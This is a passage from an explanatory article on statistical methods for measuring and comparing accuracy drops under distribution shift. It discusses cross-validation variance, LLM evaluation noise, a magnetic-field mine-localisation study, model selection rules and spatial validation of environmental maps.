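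Two other network designs gave similar results. With five folds instead of three, the average F1 margin rose to ± 0.099. The smaller test folds alone should raise it to only about ± 0.084. But these margins apply to single folds, and averaging over all five would reduce the noise.

Hinduja and colleagues compare the margin of ± 0.065 with 17 published methods, whose F1 scores on BP4D+ run from 0.627 to 0.668. Since this span of 0.041 is smaller than the margin, they conclude that much of the ranking is unreliable. But ± 0.065 is the average margin for one movement in one fold. A published score is an average over the movements, and normally over the folds too, which cancels some of the noise. If the errors for the 12 movements were independent, the average over movements in one fold would have a margin of about ± 0.023. If all 12 scores rose and fell together, the full ± 0.065 would apply.

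Averaging over three folds would reduce the smaller figure to about ± 0.013. For the difference between two methods tested on different random folds, the uncertainty would be about ± 0.019. The gap between the best and worst methods may therefore be real, but gains of 0.01 to 0.02, which Hinduja and colleagues describe as typical, are doubtful unless the methods used the same folds and a paired comparison supports them.

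One study recommends adding leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) validation and applies it to five face datasets. Its intervals come from resampling people rather than images 1,000 times, which accounts for similarity between images of the same person. For detecting raised cheeks, F1 was on average 0.17 lower on the held-out dataset than on the training sources, and the difference was significant for all five datasets. AUC was only 0.03 lower on average, and the difference was significant for three. LODO removes the randomness of dividing people into folds, but five datasets are still a small sample.

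### Training the model again

Training the same network again with a different random seed gives a different model. A researcher who claims that a training method causes a smaller gap therefore has to account for variation between seeds, while a hospital that has bought a classifier can treat it as fixed.

Differences between training runs often matter less than they seem to on ordinary test data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that the true error rates of networks from repeated runs had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their test scores varied more, mainly because each network made different chance errors on a finite test set. On shifted test data, however, there were real differences between runs. This agrees with results from the WILDS tumour task, where accuracy at the test hospital varied widely.

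Suppose five training runs score 64%, 68%, 70%, 73% and 75% on OOD data. The mean is 70%, the standard deviation is 4.3 points, and the 95% margin of error for the average over many runs is 5.3 points. But this margin applies only to that test set, because all five models were tested on the same examples.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of variation that repeated runs miss. On 100 true-or-false questions, one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Both always give the same answers, so rerunning them shows no variation. But across different sets of 100 questions, the number of right answers from a model with a true accuracy of 50% would have a standard deviation of 5, so a difference of 2 is little evidence that the second model is better. A claim about a training method needs both repeated runs and new sets of questions.

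### Cross-validation and divided drops

When the ID score comes from cross-validation, the errors in different folds are correlated, because each example is used for testing in one fold and for training in the others. A standard error that treats every held-out prediction as independent can therefore be too small. Bates and colleagues simulated a study with 90 examples and 1,000 measurements per example. Intervals based on this standard error should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

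One run of cross-validation can't solve this problem. Bates and colleagues cite a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no formula applied to a single run gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in every case. An older correction by Nadeau and Bengio applies to repeated random splits. If s² is the variance of the scores from J splits, it replaces the usual s²/J with

s² × (1/J + test examples/training examples).

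For ten splits with 90% of the data in training, the bracketed term is 0.21 instead of 0.10, which makes the interval about 1.45 times as wide. However, the correction uses only the sample sizes and the spread of the scores, so it doesn't measure how strongly the errors are correlated in a particular dataset.

Bates and colleagues instead propose nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole procedure inside the training data and compares its estimates with the errors on the fold left out. In their experiments, the resulting intervals came much closer to their stated coverage, but the method takes a lot of computing. With ten folds, the inner cross-validations alone require 90 model fits for each random division of the data, and the method uses many divisions. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) is an attempt to reduce this computation for one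 family of models.

When a drop is divided into parts, each part also needs a confidence interval. The weights and error rates used to calculate the parts are usually estimated by other machine-learning models, and the errors in these estimates typically shrink more slowly than 1/√n. An interval that treats the estimates as exact can therefore be wrong even with a lot of data. Feng and colleagues correct for the main effect of these errors, which makes their intervals valid in large samples.

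### Recent guidance for language models

Language models add another source of randomness because they can answer the same question differently each time. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging its scores before calculating the standard error. In an example where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four answers per question halve the variance of the average score. Unlimited answers would reduce it by only two thirds, because the choice of questions remains random.

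Wang shows how much pairing and averaging can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models with about 50% accuracy answer separate sets of questions, once per question, their scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging reduces this threshold to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging can also reduce the uncertainty in the gap between one model's scores on two sets of different questions, but pairing can't. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and clustered formulas to several models answering the same questions.

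*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, also asks evaluators to say what they want to estimate, and distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population needs a wider interval, and NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly on the benchmark questions but not on the wider population. The wider interval is usually the right one for a gap, since few people care about a drop between two particular lists of questions.

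Adding questions to a test doesn't always make its interval more trustworthy. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied tests in which one language model judges another's answers. The scores depend on the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt. In a safety test and a test of political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for such choices. If the errors follow a bell curve, a supposed 95% interval would then contain the true value only about 44% to 64% of the time.

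Adding questions made the interval's coverage worse in Messing's simulations, because the interval narrowed while the variation from the judge and prompt stayed the same. Using the same judge for the ID and OOD answers should remove some of this variation from a gap, because a strict judge lowers both scores. This won't help if the judge is strict about one dataset's style and lenient about the other's.

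### Bias that more data cannot remove

Intervals for random error don't account for the error from measuring the wrong thing. In the earlier example with features selected from pure noise, testing a million new samples would make the OOD score almost exact, but the gap would still be no evidence of a shift. A difference in base rates, leakage through a random split or a harder test set also biases the gap, and larger samples don't reduce that bias.

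The interval for ImageNet, 10.7 ± 0.9 points, has the same limitation. With ten times as many new images, the margin would shrink to 0.4 points, but the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found in the selection of the new images would be just as large.

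## What must stay fixed for two gaps to be comparable?

Two gaps can both have narrow intervals and still not be comparable. If one study holds out phones and another holds out people, or if they choose their models differently, the difference between their gaps may have nothing to do with the sizes of the two shifts. Even within one study, the same shift can produce different gaps.

### Finding a position underground

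Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, tested neural networks that locate a person in a mine, where satellite navigation doesn't work. Ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently from place to place, and a smartphone can record these distortions as its owner walks past. The networks had to recognise which stretch of a gallery a recording came from and which way the person was walking. The first mine, an old silver mine in Germany, had 95 such classes, most of them stretches of about 25 metres. The metric was macro precision, the average of the precision for each class.

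Platte and colleagues first split the recordings at random. They then tested on a phone that had supplied no training data, and finally on a new person with a new phone:

| Regime | Best model, silver mine | Best model, uranium mine | Median of 112 matched configurations, silver mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| New phone | 0.954 | 0.826 | 0.797 |
| New phone and new person | 0.694 | 0.611 | 0.532 |

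In the silver mine, the best score drops 4 points with a new phone. But the best models in the three regimes have different inputs and settings. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained 112 configurations under all three regimes with almost identical settings. The median loss was 14 points with a new phone and 41 with a new person as well. Subtracting the medians in the last column gives 20 and 46 points. So the gap for a new phone is 4, 14 or 20 points, depending on how one summarises the experiment.

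The best model's loss with a new phone was 17 points in the uranium mine, but this doesn't show that phones matter more there. Each person in that mine always carried the same phones, so a new phone could also mean a new person. The uranium mine had only 40 classes, with longer stretches. With two people per mine, neither experiment can show how much the gap varies from person to person.

The random split is a poor baseline because neighbouring windows overlap. If each window holds L measurements and a new one starts every s measurements, neighbours share a fraction (L − s)/L of their data. With L = 700 and s = 1, that is 99.86%. In otherwise matched configurations, raising s from 2 to 100 lowered the random-split score by a median of 26 points, although some of that loss comes from having fewer training windows. Two laboratories could therefore get very different ID scores from the same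 recordings by dividing them into windows differently. Platte and colleagues recommend stating the overlap next to every random-split score and treating the score only as an upper bound.

The random split also didn't show which configuration would work best under a shift. Sixteen of the 112 configurations used only the overall strength of the field and failed in every regime. Among the other 96, random-split scores had a rank correlation of −0.05 with scores on a new phone, while scores in the two shifted regimes had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

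### The same mine 34 months later

Platte and colleagues returned to the silver mine 34 months later and tested the old networks without retraining them. They used a phone model that hadn't been on sale during the first recordings. For the networks described here, the person carrying it was also new. Only part of the mine was accessible, so only 42 of the 95 classes could occur.

With the best type of input, the median macro precision over all 95 classes was 0.187, which is 47 points below the 0.656 for the new person in the original recordings. Half of that drop is due to the 53 classes that couldn't occur, which all count as 0 in the average. Averaging over the other 42 gives 0.187 × 95/42 = 0.422, which leaves a drop of 23 points. This is an upper limit on the effect of changes in the magnetic field, because the researchers also had to reconstruct the positions of markers that had been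 removed.

The number of classes also changes the score expected from guessing, which is 1/95 for the original test and 1/42 for the new one. The original score of 0.656 is about 62 times chance, while the new score of 0.422 is about 18 times chance.

Leaving out the missing classes creates another problem, because the score then ignores predictions of places the person can't have reached. With one type of input, the networks scored 0.355 on the 42 remaining classes but predicted that the person was in an inaccessible part of the mine 41% of the time. Platte and colleagues therefore report that percentage as well.

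### Why an average isn't enough

A mine operator installs one trained network, which may come from an unlucky training run. Platte and colleagues therefore train the same configuration many times and look at the 5% quantile, the score that 95% of the runs exceed. They approve a configuration only if this quantile is more than a chosen number of times chance level, such as five or ten. In the re-test, networks must also place people in inaccessible areas less than half as often as guessing would.

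One configuration shows why they don't use the mean. Of its 77 training runs, 34 produced a network that always predicted the same place and scored 0.0003. The other 43 scored between 0.07 and 0.75. The mean was 0.325, far above the chance level of 0.011, and a standard test of the mean gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹³. But the 5% quantile was 0.0003, well below chance. An operator who relied on the mean would have had a 44% chance of installing a useless network.

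In the re-test, the 5% quantile for a stable configuration was 0.392 over 299 runs, well above the stricter limit of 10/42 = 0.238. That may still not be good enough for a rescue team, since a multiple of chance is a poor guide to how much error the team can tolerate.

The 5% quantile can also miss rare failures. In 282 repeated runs of one configuration, most scores were near 0.94, but eight were around 0.70. The table's score of 0.694 comes from the same configuration and seems to be one of these rare low results. The repeated runs can't give a better estimate for a new person, because the logs don't list which recordings were used for testing.

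### How researchers choose the model

Researchers usually train many candidate models and keep one, and the selection rule can change the OOD score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three rules on seven image benchmarks, each with several domains, such as photographs and sketches. They tested ordinary training and eight methods meant to help models work on unseen domains:

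| Choose the model with the highest accuracy on | Ordinary training, average of 7 benchmarks | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Training domains left out in turn | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label differently in each domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method designed to ignore such unstable clues. Compared with ordinary training, IRM looks 0.2 points worse under the first rule, 2.1 points better under the second and 11.7 points better under the third.

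Colored MNIST is also the main reason the average in the second row is low. Without it, the three averages are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. The dataset has only two training domains, and *OoD-Bench* (2021) points out that leaving one out greatly reduces the training data.

*HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for activity recognition from sensor data, doesn't accept the third rule as valid for benchmarking because it leaks test-domain labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends that researchers who do use the rule apply it to several test domains at once, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them.

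Later studies disagree about whether held-out domains help with selection. In *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, Napoli and White (2024) averaged 74.7% test accuracy when they selected models on random validation data and 75.6% when they used a held-out domain. Their own method, which uses clustering to make the validation data as different as possible from the training data, reached 77.0% to 77.7%, and selection on the test domain reached 80.1%. They had deliberately picked tasks where selection made a large difference. Holding out a domain also left less varied training data. When they selected every model on test-domain data, those trained with one domain held out averaged 76.9%, against 80.1% for those trained on a random split.

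In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which tests models on new combinations of familiar attributes, ID validation was usually the better guide, but the models it selected were still an average of 9.26% less accurate than the best available. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that in five of six searches, the setting with the best ID score wasn't the best on at least one OOD test set, though most differences were small.

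In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) developed a selection rule on two image benchmarks and then tested it unchanged on two others. The rule kept the 16 of 64 candidates with the best ID validation scores, then chose the one that performed best and most evenly on held-out training domains. Over 14 test domains, it was only 0.1 points better than ID validation alone (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0), and it did worse in nine of them.

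ID validation is therefore a reasonable default, because it needs few resources and holding out domains hasn't reliably improved on it. But two gaps are comparable only if they come from the same selection rule. A researcher who switches from ID validation to test-domain selection may shrink the gap by several points without changing the training method or the data.

### Which regime is right for a map?

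Researchers who make environmental maps disagree about whether a random split is a fair test. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) predicted forest biomass in central Africa from satellite, climate and terrain data, using biomass measurements for about 60,000 squares of 1 km² each. Random ten-fold cross-validation gave an R² of 0.53, but holding out whole clusters of nearby squares gave 0.14. R² was almost zero for squares more than 100 km from the nearest training square.

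Squares up to about 120 km apart tend to have similar biomass, so a model can do well by recognising roughly where a square is. A model given only the coordinates did about as well as the one given satellite and environmental data. Ploton and colleagues concluded that random splits had hidden the poor predictive power of such models.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate each model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 training squares from the map, estimated the error with each kind of cross-validation, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training squares were spread across the map, but it underestimated the error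 when they were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error for every pattern, because they tested the model only far from its training data, while many places on the map were close to that data.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend checking a map at randomly chosen locations across the whole area. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy even if some of the locations are next to training squares, but it requires new fieldwork, which researchers often can't afford.

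The two results are compatible. The African measurements were clustered, with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random cross-validation too optimistic in that situation. But a map of the region also includes squares near the measurements. The typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare under the random split and about 82 far from any training data. If half the map were near the measurements and half far away, the error for the whole map would be √[(56.5² + 82²)/2], or about 70 tonnes per hectare, which neither kind of test alone would give.

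Roberts (2017), a review, recommends holding out blocks of data but warns that this can overstate a model's error at places between known points by forcing it to extrapolate. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon simulation with more sampling patterns, including one where the model had to predict a separate region. They recommend choosing folds so that the distances between test and training points resemble those between the places on the map and the training points. This produces something like a random split when measurements are evenly spread, and large held-out blocks when the model must predict a new region.

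Matching distances isn't always enough. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) found that it removed the bias from clustered sampling, but not from sampling that favoured certain kinds of places. The paper proposes weighting the test points to resemble the places where people will use the model. In the most detailed version of this method, the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 13% to 19% of the original.

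The held-out unit should generally match the intended use. If a mine keeps the same phones and staff, the test should use new walks by the same people with the same phones. If it hires new staff, the test should use people who were not in the training data.

### What to report

A reader can judge whether two gaps are comparable only if both studies report how they measured them:

| What to report | Confound it helps to control |
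|---|---|
| The held-out unit and the intended use | A test that is easier or harder than real use |
| Both scores, the metric and the chance level | Different starting levels or numbers of classes |
| Numbers of examples and of people, devices or sites | A result that depends on a few unusual groups |
| The base rate in each test set | Differences in class balance |
| Preprocessing fitted on training data only, and any overlap between examples | Leakage |
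| The rule for choosing the model and the data it used | Tuning on the OOD test set |
| Results for several models | Peculiarities of one model |
| An interval, and what would vary if the study were repeated | Chance |
| If possible, the score of a model trained on target data | A harder test set |

When the metric is F1, Hinduja and colleagues recommend reporting AUC as well.

Most of these items take almost no extra work, because researchers already have the information, but retraining takes a lot of compute. The mine study used 7,003 training runs and 3,237 hours of GPU time. Platte and colleagues suggest a smaller version with 59 runs of one configuration, which would take about 22 hours. The chance that all 59 runs score above the true 5% quantile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the lowest score is a valid lower bound on that quantile at the 95% level.

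But that covers only one held-out group. Repeating it for each of ten hospitals would take 590 runs, or about 220 hours at the same speed. For a large language model, even one extra training run may be too expensive. Researchers can hold out several hospitals at a time to save runs, but each model then has less training data, which may widen the gap. Testing an existing model on newly collected data, as in the 34-month re-test, requires new labels but no retraining.

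If every study used the same official split, their gaps would be easier to compare, but the split might not match what any particular user needs. A hospital can report the official gap for comparison with other studies, and a second gap, measured with a held-out unit it chooses, for its own decision.
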